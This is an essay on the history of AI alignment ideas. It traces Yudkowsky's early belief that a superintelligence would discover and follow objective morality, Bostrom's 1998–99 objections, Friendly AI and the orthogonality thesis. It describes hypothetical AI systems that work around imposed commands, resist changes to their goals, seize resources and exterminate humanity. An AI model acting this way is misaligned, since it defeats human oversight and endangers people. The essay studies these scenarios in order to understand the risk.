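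From then on, Yudkowsky accepted only part of the benevolence inference. He still expected a superintelligence to discover what was right and do it, but he no longer assumed that what was right would be good for people. In December 1998, assuming that meaning and reality exist, he put the chance that the Singularity was a good thing at 98 percent and the chance that human awareness was a good thing at 40 percent. He was not proposing to exterminate anyone himself, but he would leave that decision to a superintelligence even if he knew that it would kill everyone.

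### The argument for building it anyway

Someone who expects a machine to be kind has an obvious reason to build it. Yudkowsky needed a different reason, and he wanted one that did not depend on human desires, which he regarded as evolution's goals rather than people's own. He found it in what he called "a tight logic chain of minimal length". With its assumptions filled in, the chain runs as follows:

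1. Either at least one goal has value, or none does.
2. If none does, every option is worth zero, so this possibility gives no reason to prefer one option to another.
3. If some goal does have value, people do not know what it is.
4. A superintelligence could find out, and would act on what it found.
5. People should therefore build a superintelligence.

The second step is sound, within limits. A person choosing between two lottery tickets can ignore the chance that the organisers will cancel the draw, since both tickets would then be worthless. Similarly, Yudkowsky thought people could act as if life had meaning without proving that it did.

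Yudkowsky's 2008 reconstruction of the argument also included a reply to anyone who feared that the machine would destroy humanity. Such a person had to believe either that destroying humanity was right, in which case the machine should do it, or that nothing was right, in which case building the machine could not be wrong.

Yudkowsky labelled two of his assumptions when he debated the argument on the list. LA1, a "logical assumption", was that moral questions have "unique, observer-independent answers external from our opinions". In *Re: Singularity: Individual, Borg, Death?*, Yudkowsky (1998) defended it by arguing that if LA1 were false, he could do whatever he wanted and there would be no true reason why he was wrong. He wanted to behave as if LA1 were true, so doing so would be rational whether or not it was true.

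Bostrom quoted RA1, a "rational assumption", as "I don't know what the objective morality is and neither do you", and thought it was false. Yudkowsky called it rational rather than logical because it was partly a claim about human nature, that people who are certain they are right do not listen to arguments. When Bostrom said everyone knew that torturing innocent people for fun was wrong, Yudkowsky would say only that there was at least a 90 percent probability that such torture was "not right". He conceded that his argument depended on RA1. If a radio message from another civilisation contained the meaning of life, nobody would need a superintelligence to look for it.

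Yudkowsky called LA1 and RA1 together "Externalism", because they placed morality outside anyone's opinions. Philosophers instead use the word for the view that a person can judge an act to be right and have no motivation to do it. Yudkowsky assumed that a superintelligence would act on the moral truth once it had found it, which is closer to the opposing view, moral internalism.

His 1999 version for general readers, *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*, described humanity's role in the cosmos as "to become or create our successors". An admirer's post on LessWrong, *Real meaning of life has been found*, quotes the passage in which he asked whether an AI with no goals could reason its way to one and answered that it could.

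In a February 1999 message, *Re: FAQ Additions (Posthuman mind control)*, Yudkowsky described how an AI with no goals could derive one. It would consider the possibility that some goal has value, and would ignore the possibility that none does, for the reason in step two. It could then act as if there were a valuable goal, G, whose content it did not know. If it also had the general rule that thinking about a goal helps to achieve it, it would start to think about G. Yudkowsky called goals derived this way Interim goals, and they would guide the AI until it found the real one.

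A month later, Yudkowsky (1999) revised the theory in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*. The AI no longer had to assume that the right goal was the same for every observer, only that one of its options was "most correct", and he allowed readers to add "to the AI". This made the reasoning easier to defend but removed much of its moral force, since the option that is most correct to an AI might be terrible for everyone else.

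### Why he would not choose a goal for it

Moravec wanted people to program robot-run companies with a version of Asimov's Three Laws. Yudkowsky considered this kind of plan the greatest known danger to humanity, worse than nuclear war. In his view, a Power could be ethical only if it could override the drives it started with, and a permanent command to protect humans would prevent that. A Power under such a command would have a god's mind and the "emotional maturity of a flatworm". Sooner or later it would look for a way around the command, would almost certainly succeed, and might then turn on the people who imposed it. If the command did hold, he expected a well-meaning dictatorship that nobody could challenge.

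He made the ban a principle of AI design in 1998. His technical essay of that year, "Coding a Transhuman AI", had a section called "The Prime Directive: No Asimov Laws", according to the contents list in its announcement, *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI*. The directive was never to let "arbitrary, illogical, or untruthful goals" into the AI. In a related message, *Re: AI Prime Directive*, he proposed testing any rule that people wanted to add by asking whether the AI could have thought of it unaided, using only logic. If it could not, he argued, the rule was a coercion and would drive the AI insane.

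The writer Damien Broderick asked how any "limited mortal" could know in advance what another mind would regard as arbitrary. Yudkowsky (1998), in another message titled *Re: AI Prime Directive*, replied that human ignorance was no excuse for adding every coercion people liked. But Broderick's question is just as much of a problem for a machine with no chosen goal. A program that searches for the right goal needs a test for recognising it, and its programmers have to supply that test or the means of developing one. They would still influence which goal the machine adopted, but less openly.

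Yudkowsky also doubted that a chosen goal would last. If a self-improving AI lost an arbitrary goal during one of its many redesigns, nothing would restore that goal, whereas the AI could always work out a logical goal again. In *Singularity Analysis*, he gave an 85 percent chance that logical goals were certain to win beyond some level of intelligence, at least in AI systems that humans could design. Even if they were not certain to win, he thought they almost certainly would. He listed superintelligences with "essentially arbitrary goals" as a "very slightly plausible" possibility, so his view was compatible with the orthogonality thesis.

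All of this assumes that there are logical goals for the AI to rediscover. If there are none, the AI has nothing to replace its arbitrary goals with, and it has every reason to copy them carefully each time it redesigns itself.

### The missing probability

An example shows what the argument for building a superintelligence leaves out. Suppose that, if life has meaning, a superintelligence that finds and follows the right goal is worth 100, one that follows a wrong goal is worth −100, and not building a superintelligence is worth 10. These numbers are invented, but the same problem would arise with any others.

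| | Life has no meaning | Life has meaning, and the machine follows the right goal | Life has meaning, and the machine follows a wrong goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 0 | 100 | −100 |
| Do not build | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The expected value of a choice is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Let *m* be the probability that life has meaning, and *q* the probability that the machine finds and follows the right goal if there is one. Building then has an expected value of *m* × (100*q* − 100(1 − *q*)), or *m* × (200*q* − 100). Not building has an expected value of *m* × 10.

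Both totals contain *m*, so it cancels out, as Yudkowsky said it would. A person who thinks there is a one percent chance that life has meaning should make the same choice as someone who is sure of it. But the choice still depends on *q*. Building is better only if 200*q* − 100 is greater than 10, which means *q* must be greater than 0.55. If *q* is 0.98, building is worth 96 when life has meaning, and the case for it is overwhelming. If *q* is 0.5, building is worth nothing, and it is better not to build. If a wrong goal were ten times as bad, at −1,000, *q* would have to be greater than about 0.92.

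The argument as Yudkowsky recalled it in 2008 omits *q* and treats the machine as certain, or nearly certain, to succeed. His reply to people who feared that the machine would destroy humanity has the same gap. He considered only two views they might hold, that destroying humanity was right or that nothing was right. Most of them presumably believed that it was wrong and that the machine might do it anyway.

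In 1998, Yudkowsky told Bostrom that if superintelligences did not obey morality "we have a REAL problem", but that he saw no way to find out "short of trying it". As the table shows, trying it is a poor test, because people would learn that *q* was low only by building the machine and getting the −100, and they might not survive to use what they had learned. Yudkowsky's best answer was that waiting was dangerous too, because humanity might destroy itself first. That lowers the value of not building, and so the *q* needed to justify building. If not building were worth −50, for example, *q* would need to be greater than only 0.25. This is a reasonable argument about risk, but it depends on estimates of several dangers, and he had set out to avoid such estimates by using logic alone.

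### "Should" as a force

In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky explained why he had barely questioned whether the machine would obey morality. He had thought of "should" as an "abstract essence of compellingness", so any mind that worked out what it should do would have to do it. On this view, a superintelligence could fail only by making a mistake in its reasoning, the kind of failure that intelligence is best at preventing.

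He had made a related mistake about value. He had treated a meaningless life as one in which every outcome has a value of zero, as if value were a substance that the universe might lack. But only differences in value matter to a decision. If every outcome were worth 100, people would still have no reason to choose one over another. Someone who thinks of value as a substance can easily imagine a clever enough mind detecting it, as a physicist might detect a new particle. Thinking of value this way hides the question of whose preferences the differences in value reflect.

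Yudkowsky's biggest unstated assumption was that by "right", people mean a reason that could move every possible mind. But value could be real for humans without moving every mind. It might be true that torture is wrong and that human lives matter, even if a paperclip maximizer that understood this perfectly had no reason to care.

Yudkowsky's argument leaves out the case in which something matters, but not to every possible mind. Life has meaning here, so the case doesn't cancel out, and a superintelligence can't be relied on to do what is right. A machine with no chosen goal would end up with a good one only by luck. Suppose the chance of that is one in twenty, and that the machine would be certain to succeed if morality did move every mind. With the values in the table, building it would be the better choice only for someone at least 53 percent sure that, if anything matters, it matters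 to every possible mind. Few philosophical claims deserve that much confidence, and Yudkowsky was unsure whether objective morality existed.

Members of the Extropians list raised similar possibilities in December 1998. Alejandro Dubrovsky suggested that the right answer to a moral question might depend on the observer, and that people could still be wrong about it. Yudkowsky replied, "True," but set the idea aside because he knew of no version that was both as plausible as objective morality and a strong reason to avoid the Singularity.

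Two days later, in *Re: Singularity: Individual, Borg, Death?*, Dan Fabulich (1998) gave him such a reason. Fabulich pointed out that many people without an objective morality still find their lives meaningful, because their existing concerns give them direction. A superintelligence might likewise have its own concerns and pursue them. Fabulich also doubted that it could reason its way out of them. Borrowing a point from the writer Douglas Hofstadter, he argued that a mind with rules for breaking its rules is following a different set of rules. A superintelligence would therefore have to judge any new goal by standards it already had, and these might lead it away from the right one.

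In 2008, Yudkowsky blamed his mistake partly on examining his own arguments less closely than other people's. He was good at finding flaws in theirs and could have found this one with the same effort. Because he thought he had proved that he could ignore the possibility that life had no meaning, he saw no need to define "meaning" or "intelligence" precisely. By September 2000, in *Re: Goals was: Transparency and IP*, he had accepted that programmers could give an AI default goals in case there was no meaning of life to find.

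### From "is" to "ought"

David Hume observed that writers on morality often move from statements about what is to statements about what people ought to do, without explaining how. Many philosophers have concluded that an "ought" cannot be logically deduced from facts alone. This is a serious problem for a machine that starts with no goals and is supposed to reach one by logic.

Yudkowsky answered that the objection proves too much. If an "ought" can come only from another "ought", then by the same reasoning a cause can come only from another cause and a real thing only from another real thing, so nothing could ever have begun to exist. Since things do exist, he thought this kind of reasoning must be flawed. This is how he recalled his answer in 2008, and his messages from the time support his account. In 1996, he had compared the meaning of life to the First Cause. In December 1998, he wrote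 that he could find no good reason why either objective morality or objective reality should exist, and hoped that both had an explanation that humans were not intelligent enough to understand.

The comparison fails because people can see that the universe exists, even if they don't know how or whether it began, but nobody has comparable evidence of an "ought" that applies to every mind. Yudkowsky had likened choosing the wrong goal to having a hallucination, but people can usually expose a hallucination by checking it against their other senses or asking someone else. In a passage that Fabulich quotes, Yudkowsky conceded that people have no perceptions of moral value and cannot test a choice by experiment. At best, the comparison shows that a first "ought" is possible, but it gives no reason to think that one exists or that a machine that found it would care.

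Yudkowsky's goalless AI does not avoid the problem either. When it ignores the possibility that nothing matters and acts as if something does, it is already relying on an "ought", namely that it should choose the option with the highest expected value. A machine that really had no goals could do the same calculation, get the same answer and have no reason to act on it.

Yudkowsky recalled that he had also grouped morality with two other "hard problems", why anything exists and how consciousness arises. He suspected they were connected, because the experience of pleasure seemed one of the things most likely to be good in itself. He also believed that no computation could produce consciousness, and that the brain must use some undiscovered physics, perhaps involving quantum mechanics and small loops in time. He took this as further proof that people needed a superintelligence to solve the problem.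 But if he was right about consciousness, a superintelligence running on an ordinary computer could never feel pleasure, and so might lack the experience he thought most likely to show what is good.

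## Bostrom's objection in 1998 and Yudkowsky's change of mind

Bostrom argued on the Extropians list that people should choose a superintelligence's values before building it. He and Yudkowsky debated this in December 1998 and again early in 1999, and neither persuaded the other. About four years later, Yudkowsky gave up his position for reasons that partly matched Bostrom's.

Bostrom had been asking what would motivate a superintelligence since at least January 1997. In *Superintelligences' motivation* (1997), a message to the list, he imagined an "autopotent" machine, one that fully understands and controls its own workings. Suppose its makers ask it to solve a hard physics problem and reward success with pleasure. If it ultimately wants pleasure, it will rewire itself to feel pleasure directly and abandon the problem. If it ultimately wants the problem solved, rewiring itself in this way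 would not help, so it will work on the problem.

The machine is equally intelligent in both cases, and its final goal determines what it does. Bostrom used this point against the popular idea that superintelligences would devote themselves to intellectual or spiritual pursuits. He saw no reason to expect this unless someone had built them to value such things, and he warned against assuming that human psychology would carry over to them. The same doubt applies to kindness, although he did not mention it.

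### The exchange of December 1998

On 4 December, Bostrom disputed RA1, Yudkowsky's assumption that nobody yet knows what objective morality requires. He thought people already knew many simple moral truths. One might be that people now alive should get the chance to survive into the world after the Singularity. If so, building a superintelligence as fast as possible would not always be right. People should wait a year, for example, if that would greatly improve everyone's chances of surviving.

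Bostrom expected Yudkowsky to reply that humans value their own survival only because of how they evolved. He wrote that the laws of physics may be arbitrary too, but they are still real. He added that "moral" and "good" are words in a human language, so nobody should be surprised if their meaning has something to do with human concerns.

Yudkowsky answered about three hours later. He wrote that if saving people was truly right, the minds that existed after the Singularity would follow the same reasoning and save them, and if the reasoning was wrong, they would ignore it. He concluded that humans could leave moral obligations to the superintelligences and stop trying to impose their own "moral guesses". He also repeated his warning that delay was dangerous.

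He then parodied Bostrom's point about language by arguing that someone in the past could have defended a flat Earth by saying that "real" and "true" are also words in a human language. The parody works against anyone who thinks that agreement makes a belief true, but Bostrom had claimed less than that. People could discover that the Earth is not flat because they already knew what "flat" meant. They might likewise discover that one of their moral beliefs is mistaken, but they would need to know roughly what "mistaken" meant in this case.

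Dan Fabulich joined the discussion the same afternoon. Yudkowsky had written that people judge any new system of values by the one they already have, and he hoped a superintelligence could escape this. Fabulich asked why it would be any different: "Just because you're superintelligent doesn't mean you're transcendent." Two days later, he argued that a superintelligence would have its own "trajectory" and would judge every new goal from within it. If Fabulich was right, the machine's starting point mattered a great deal, and Yudkowsky was proposing to leave it to chance.

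In his next message, which Yudkowsky quoted at length on 6 December, Bostrom distinguished knowing what is right from wanting to do it. He was "not at all certain that being superintelligent implies being moral". He noted that some very intelligent people are also very wicked, and he did not see why wickedness should become impossible above some threshold of intelligence. He was willing to grant that a sufficiently intelligent mind could recognise good and bad, but whether it would act on that knowledge was "a different question" that depended on how altruistic it was. He concluded that people should build strong moral drives into superintelligences and tie those drives to a moral system that greatly values human survival.

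Bostrom therefore more or less accepted the first step of the main argument for benevolence, that a smarter mind knows better what is right. He doubted the second and third steps, that this knowledge would motivate the machine and would outweigh its other desires. His remedy also addressed the fourth step, since the builders would choose a morality under which people did well.

Yudkowsky called this "exactly the wrong answer". He asked what the machine would do if two of its values conflicted, and challenged Bostrom to define "human". He warned that a machine with too rigid a definition might keep people alive almost forever, screaming, and forbid them to relieve their boredom or copy their minds into computers. He said he would prefer a quick death. He argued that any error in the original values would either cancel out or grow as the machine developed, and if it grew, he had no idea where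 the machine would end up. If people would otherwise be exterminated, he gave built-in values a 1 percent chance of leading them to paradise instead.

He wanted programmers to make the AI look for correct answers without giving it a particular set of them. He also thought that guaranteeing its kindness to humans would be as immoral as torturing children to death, "but with a much higher certainty of evil". This is hard to reconcile with RA1, because someone who does not know what objective morality requires has no basis for being so sure that it forbids favouring humans.

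On 7 December, Bostrom (1998) set out his two-part plan. People should define a moral system that places great value on their survival and on their gradual development into posthumans. They should then give the superintelligence a strong desire to live by that system. The machine would be intelligent enough to work out how they had meant it to apply in particular cases. He answered the question of what would happen if they got it wrong with "Then possibly we're fucked." But he thought the endless screaming was unlikely, and as a safeguard he suggested a clause that would let humans or their descendants overrule the other rules by democratic decision.

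Bostrom also answered the charge that favouring humans was immoral. Even if it was slightly wrong, he argued, people wanted to survive, and it was too much to ask them to engineer "our own martyrdom". He granted that a few humans who refused to upload might waste resources, but said the universe has plenty. He then told Yudkowsky that protecting humans was a form of insurance. If human life turned out to have great moral value, and people had let a selfish superintelligence destroy it, the result would be hundreds of times worse than what Hitler did.

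The insurance argument compares a small, certain loss with a large, uncertain one. Let *p* be the probability that human life has great moral value, *V* that value, and *c* the value of the resources people would use. Protecting people is worthwhile if *p* × *V* is greater than *c*. If *c* is a millionth of *V*, then *p* only has to be greater than one in a million, and Yudkowsky himself put the chance that human awareness was a good thing at 40 percent that month. A moral superintelligence would do this calculation for itself, so the insurance is for the case where the superintelligence is not moral, which Yudkowsky had no plan for.

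The next day, Bostrom replied to another member, John Clark, who thought nobody could keep control of a mind far more intelligent than their own. Bostrom wanted to choose the machines' values so that they would not want to hurt anyone, rather than use force. He wrote, "If nobody wants to commit crimes, you don't need any police." Billy Brown answered that even simple programs have bugs, and that an AI able to improve itself would contain at least several hundred thousand lines of constantly changing code. He predicted that a fixed set of morals would eventually break and that a changeable set would mutate unpredictably.

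Bostrom and Yudkowsky had each found a serious problem with the other's plan. Yudkowsky had no good reason to think that knowing moral truth would make a machine care about it, and Bostrom had no good way to specify what the machine should care about. Bostrom's own distinction also counted against his solution. A superintelligence with too rigid a definition of "human" would understand that its makers had meant something else, but by his reasoning, understanding this would not make it want to do what they had meant.

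In February 1999, Bostrom filled this gap by proposing that people give the machine a further desire, to interpret all its values as its creators had intended. He thought this would "easily" prevent unintended consequences. It reduces the problem, because the builders would need to get one desire right instead of a long list. But they would have to build in that desire before the machine was intelligent enough to understand anyone's intentions, and Brown's point about bugs still applied.

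### Whether a machine needs goals

That February, members of the list were discussing a proposed FAQ entry about programming posthumans to follow a moral code. Brown called such programming mind control. Bostrom replied that responsible parents give their children good values all the time. He added that a being with a fundamental value does not want to change that value, so it would not feel trapped. Yudkowsky offered himself as a counterexample. He was trying to abolish his own survival instinct, because evolution had produced it for reasons unrelated to what was right.

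Bostrom and Yudkowsky came close to a compromise. Bostrom suggested initially giving superintelligences respect for human rights as a fundamental value, while leaving them free to think about morality and eventually to rewrite themselves. If there was an objective morality, they would find it and change their values to match. Yudkowsky said he would be happy with this "as a rational outcome of the debate", though he would have preferred to influence the AI through what it knew. He worried that an AI might go insane if the goals people gave it conflicted with the ones it derived for itself.

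Bostrom's offer was a good one because the starting values might save everyone's life if Yudkowsky was wrong about superintelligences, and would do little harm if he was right, apart from that risk of insanity.

Bostrom also found a fault in the expected-value argument for building a machine to search for the right goal. The argument depends on searching being better than not searching, but someone who knew nothing about objective values could not rule out that searching was terrible. To recommend any action, Yudkowsky had to assume that people already knew something about what was valuable.

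On 25 February, Yudkowsky took the more radical position that superintelligences probably would not have goal systems at all. A goal system is a separate part of a mind that holds its goals, and he thought it was an accident of human design. He considered goals "*entirely unnecessary*" and thought an AI would make choices using its knowledge and methods of reasoning, and that those choices would change as it became more intelligent.

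Bostrom thought this was impossible by definition. To act intelligently is to act for a purpose, so anything that behaves intelligently has goals, even if it has no emotions. He gave the example of a shrewd military commander who feels no emotion but still knows that he is trying to defeat the enemy.

Yudkowsky and Bostrom were partly talking about different things. Yudkowsky meant a component that an engineer could point to, and Bostrom meant the outcome towards which an agent directs its actions. A machine could have no list of goals in its code and still reliably turn everything around it into paperclips. So even if Yudkowsky was right about how superintelligences would work, people still needed to ask what one would do to the world.

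In March, Bostrom described a very simple agent to explain what he meant by a fundamental value. RatioBot exists in a small two-dimensional world on a computer screen and has two parts. One is a long list of possible states of that world, each with a number for its value. The other simulates every possible sequence of RatioBot's next ten moves, looks up the results on the list, and chooses the sequence that leads to the highest number. A slightly smarter version, RatioBotII, can look further ahead and set itself subgoals.

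RatioBotII has the same goals as RatioBot but is better at achieving them. An engineer could replace every number on the list without making either robot less intelligent. Yudkowsky objected that human minds do not work this way, and that people treat their purposes as claims that could be true or false and may drop a purpose when its justification fails. He asked Bostrom whether Bostrom's own fundamental values were true. Bostrom agreed about human minds but said he did not understand the question. He considered it an open question whether AI systems would keep the values people gave them.

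By this time, Yudkowsky said his fundamental value was to "do what is right". He had previously wanted to survive, then to serve humanity, then to bring about the Singularity. Bostrom thought the new value was close to "Do what is the best thing to do", which is uninformative. Yudkowsky replied that it made a difference to him, because he would give up on the Singularity if he came to think it was wrong. He added that he would oppose any attempt to wipe out humanity, and that a mind intelligent enough to do so without making a horrible mistake would succeed despite his opposition.

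Later that month, in *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, Fabulich (1999) returned to the possibility that a goal can matter to one agent and not to another. He imagined an AI that breaks him down for spare parts. The AI values this result positively and he values it negatively. If value is relative to each agent, both are correct, and he would be right not to help build the AI. The next day, in a reply to someone else, Yudkowsky wrote that with enough superintelligence, people would arrive at the same truth whatever ideas they started with. But he acknowledged that superintelligent minds might be "sensitive to the initial conditions".

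### A backup plan

Yudkowsky started to change his mind in 2000, according to his essay *That Tiny Note of Discord*. He still believed he had proved that building a superintelligence was right if anything was. Then it occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life had no meaning. He could easily reply from his theory that nothing would be right in that case, including respecting people's preferences. But these people had a reason to oppose his project and support a safer one, and he hated the idea of anyone fighting over the Singularity.

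Yudkowsky thought in particular of Brian Atkins, whose money had started the Singularity Institute, through which Yudkowsky planned to build AI. Atkins would presumably rather not die, whether or not life had meaning, and Yudkowsky did not want to take his money under false pretences. Yudkowsky therefore began to work out how to write a fallback morality into an AI, in case superintelligences did not derive their own motives from pure logic. He later thought his reasons for starting this work mattered less than the work itself, which made him consider in technical detail how an AI could have a morality.

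The result was *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a near-book-length work on designing benevolent AI. Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" to mean AI that benefits people and does not harm them, even after it has become far more intelligent than they are. He divided the task into three problems: getting a particular decision right (Friendship content), learning what is Friendly (acquisition), and building an AI that wants to learn it (structure). He thought only structure was unique to Friendly AI. A more intelligent machine could put more intelligence into learning to be Friendly, "if the AI wants to acquire Friendliness". Bostrom had made the same distinction between knowledge and motivation in 1998.

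Yudkowsky still took his own objection about mistaken values seriously. He regarded programmer error as "nearly certain" and wanted an AI that could recover from it. A sceptic might imagine an AI that exterminates humanity by turning the solar system into computers to solve a famous mathematical problem. Yudkowsky pointed out that the sceptic and everyone listening know at once that this would be unfriendly. An AI that fully understood how people make that judgement might not need a perfect definition of friendliness. Bostrom had similarly hoped that a superintelligence would understand what its makers had intended, but Yudkowsky added the task of designing a machine that would want to use that understanding.

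He explained his caution with an analogy to a toll bridge. Planners estimating revenue conservatively assume that half as many people as expected will cross, while engineers designing the bridge conservatively assume that ten times as many will, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. For Friendly AI, he similarly assumed that the machine might become superintelligent within weeks or hours, that it might be powerful enough not to need human cooperation, and that its programmers would make fundamental philosophical errors.

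In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, Yudkowsky recalled that he had regarded Friendly AI at this stage as a contingency plan for "the unlikely event that life turns out to be meaningless". He sounded more worried in the 2001 work, where he wrote that the future of humanity was at stake, but both could be true of someone preparing for a disaster he thinks improbable. Having a backup plan made it easier for him to doubt his theory, because he could admit a 10 percent and then a 20 percent chance of being wrong without concluding that the world was doomed. He still wanted to start writing the AI as soon as the institute had enough money.

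### The optimization process

Yudkowsky wrote in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that he finally broke with his earlier view when he understood the general idea of an optimization process, which is any process that "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible". In 2002, he had been writing about how natural selection produced human intelligence, and had thought of the two as opposites because selection works blindly while intelligence looks ahead. Then, for a science-fiction story, he invented a physical effect that forced a particular outcome and so constrained the events leading up to it. The effect had no mind and had not evolved, but it steered events as selection and intelligence did.

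He had come close to this idea in 2001, when he used a thermostat to explain goal-oriented behaviour. A thermostat switches on the heating at 72 degrees and the air conditioning at 74, and so steers a room towards 73 without thinking that 73 is the right temperature. But he still thought of an AI's goals as something like human wants, so it was natural to ask whether the AI would see that some goals were better than others, or realise that its programmers had meant something else. These questions no longer seemed to make sense when he imagined a process that simply steers the future towards certain outcomes.

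An optimization process of the kind he now had in mind contains a model, which predicts what each action would lead to, and a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. It chooses the action with the highest expected utility:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

Here P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of outcome *o* if the machine takes action *a*, U(*o*) is the utility of that outcome, and Σ means the machine adds up the results for all outcomes. More intelligence gives the machine better probabilities and more actions to consider, but it does not change U.

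Suppose two equally intelligent machines predict that a new factory would make a million paperclips and poison a town. The machine whose utility function counts paperclips builds the factory, and the one whose utility function counts healthy people does not. Neither has made an error that more intelligence would correct. The first machine's model could even include "poisoning people is wrong" as a true statement. That would affect its choice only if it changed how many paperclips the machine expected, perhaps because people who believed the statement might try to shut the factory down.

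This ended Yudkowsky's old view because he had thought of "should" as a force that would move any mind that understood it, and the formula has no place for such a force. He had once considered superintelligences with arbitrary goals barely plausible, but now he saw that a machine could steer the future anywhere, depending on its utility function, so someone would have to make it steer towards what was right. The formula does not prove that every intelligent machine must work like this, and a believer in the old view could still hope that people would build a different kind. But then a good outcome would depend on how people designed the machine, whereas Yudkowsky had expected intelligence alone to be enough to make it benevolent.

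RatioBot has the same two parts, with a list as its utility function and a simulator as its model, so Bostrom had described almost the same design to Yudkowsky in March 1999. Yudkowsky dismissed it then as a poor description of human minds, which it was. He seems to have needed to stop using humans as his starting point before he could change his mind. Even in 2002, when Emil Gilliam suggested that Yudkowsky's plans for AI were too close to human intelligence, Yudkowsky answered that a completely alien mind would probably be too difficult for people to build.

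With the new idea, he finally admitted that his 1997 design would certainly have wiped out humanity, and for no purpose. As far as the design made sense at all, he thought it would have turned everything within its reach into "generic tools", such as computers with no programs to run and stores of energy with no use. One would expect this from a machine still looking for its goal, since computers and energy would help with almost any goal it might find. If there was no goal to find, it would never stop collecting them.

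Yudkowsky was not sure when these events happened. He wrote that he remembered the important ones but not their order, "let alone what year", and that people who were there had already corrected him once. He also recalled that in 2002 he still thought the 1997 plan might have worked, and that he had missed the problem for six years, which suggests 2003. His change of mind probably came no later than May 2004, when he remarked in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) that "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be a more accurate name than "Artificial Intelligence".

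### Where the machine would get its method

In *Could Anything Be Right?*, Yudkowsky raised another objection to his earlier view. He had expected a superintelligence with no built-in morality to work out what was right. He now called such a machine a "ghost of perfect emptiness". It would need a procedure for discovering morality, and if its programmers had not supplied one, it would need a procedure for finding that procedure, and so on. At some point, the programmers would have to write something into the first version of the machine.

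Yudkowsky had once thought that even an empty mind would see that it ought to think about morality. But thinking means running a particular computation. Before the mind can decide to run it, it needs a reason to expect the answer to be more informative than a Ouija board's, and a way to interpret that answer. Bostrom had made a similar argument in 1999.

Scientists can revise any theory and even their idea of what counts as evidence, so they seem to manage without such a guarantee. But Yudkowsky pointed out that they start with an instinctive sense of truth, and would have found the arguments for science unappealing without it. People likewise start with some sense of right and wrong. Someone who cannot define morality can still reasonably expect to recognise it because their human brain responds to moral arguments, while a machine built without any moral sense would have no way to recognise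 it.

He also asked what would make something morality if no human could perceive it or find any argument for it appealing. He said it might as well be a stone tablet inscribed "Thou shalt murder" with no reason given. A reader commented that this objection was about arbitrariness, not about whether people could know what morality was, and that instincts in human DNA are just as arbitrary as a commandment on a tablet.

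The reader had a point, since Yudkowsky's tablet does not prove that moral truth must be within human reach, and the younger Yudkowsky had distrusted evolved instincts for much the same reason. But the regress is a problem even for someone who thinks the tablet might be right. A machine could follow the tablet's instruction only if it could find the tablet, recognise it as morality and want to obey it, and an empty machine can do none of these.

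## What the orthogonality thesis says and how it answers the inference

In 1998, Bostrom told Yudkowsky that a superintelligence might know what was right and still not do it. In 2012, in the journal *Minds and Machines*, Bostrom named the idea behind this warning the orthogonality thesis. He called intelligence and final goals "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", meaning that an agent could in principle combine "more or less any level of intelligence" with "more or less any final goal".

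Lines are orthogonal if they meet at right angles, like the axes of a graph. Bostrom asks readers to imagine a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, where each point is a possible agent. One superintelligence far along the intelligence axis might want to cure diseases, and another might want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay. The picture is rough. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that motivations have no natural order, so nobody can say which of them belong higher up the axis.

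### What each part means

The thesis is about final goals because intelligence clearly affects instrumental ones. A clever paperclip maximizer would want to study physics because it would see that physics could help it make paperclips, while a dim one would not. In the same paper, Bostrom also argues that agents with very different final goals will often want the same means, such as resources and their own survival. He calls this second thesis instrumental convergence. The orthogonality thesis allows for a superintelligence that does not care about people, and instrumental convergence explains why such a machine might harm them.

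Bostrom uses "intelligence" in the instrumental sense because it is the most useful one for predicting what a machine will do. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an encyclopedia article that Yudkowsky edited, adds that if a machine could build Dyson spheres (vast structures for collecting a star's energy), refusing to call it intelligent would not make it less powerful. Armstrong thought "efficiency" would be a better word, and kept "intelligence" only because everyone else used it.

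"In principle" means that the thesis is about which agents are possible. Bostrom adds in a footnote that even people who knew how to make a superintelligence might find it hard to give it a particular goal. The thesis therefore implies that a kind machine is possible, but it doesn't include a method for building one.

The "more or less" in the thesis allows for exceptions, and Bostrom gives three. First, a very simple mind may lack the memory for a very complex goal, so a thermostat could not have a just society as its goal. Second, a goal has to be connected to the way an agent makes decisions, which takes processing power. Saving the words "world peace" on a computer's disk does not give the computer that goal. Third, an intelligent agent that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

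Armstrong writes more bluntly that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". One of his examples is an agent that wants to impress people who want it to be less efficient. Another is an agent that wants to prove the Gödel statement of the more intelligent being it could become, a mathematical statement which that being could not prove. Becoming more intelligent would not help, because the statement to be proved would change too. Armstrong also excludes goals that would cripple any agent that had them, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to write down or twenty years to check. But he allows impossible goals, such as disproving a basic law of logic, which an agent could want but would fail to achieve however intelligent it was.

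Armstrong's restricted thesis says that highly intelligent agents can have more or less any final goal, provided the goal is not too complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. He mentions only high intelligence because it is always possible to make an agent less intelligent.

None of these exceptions supports the inference from intelligence to benevolence. Making paperclips is a simple goal and has nothing to do with the agent's own intelligence, so the exceptions don't rule out a paperclip maximizer. The exception for complexity is more likely to rule out kindness, since what people want from a kind machine is much harder to describe than a paperclip.

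### Paperclips and possible minds

Bostrom had most of the idea by 2003, when he published the paper that describes a paperclip-making superintelligence. He listed ways superintelligence would differ from other technologies, one of which was that artificial minds "need not have humanlike motives". His first example was a superintelligence whose highest goal is to serve humanity, or one particular person, and which has no desire to rebel. His second was the paperclip maximizer, which would resist any attempt to change its goal. He wrote that if programmers built the maximizer by mistake, it would turn first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

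The example of the willing servant is as important as the better-known one of the paperclips. Someone who assumes that any intelligent machine would resent taking orders makes the same kind of mistake as someone who assumes that it would be kind, because both infer a particular motive from intelligence alone.

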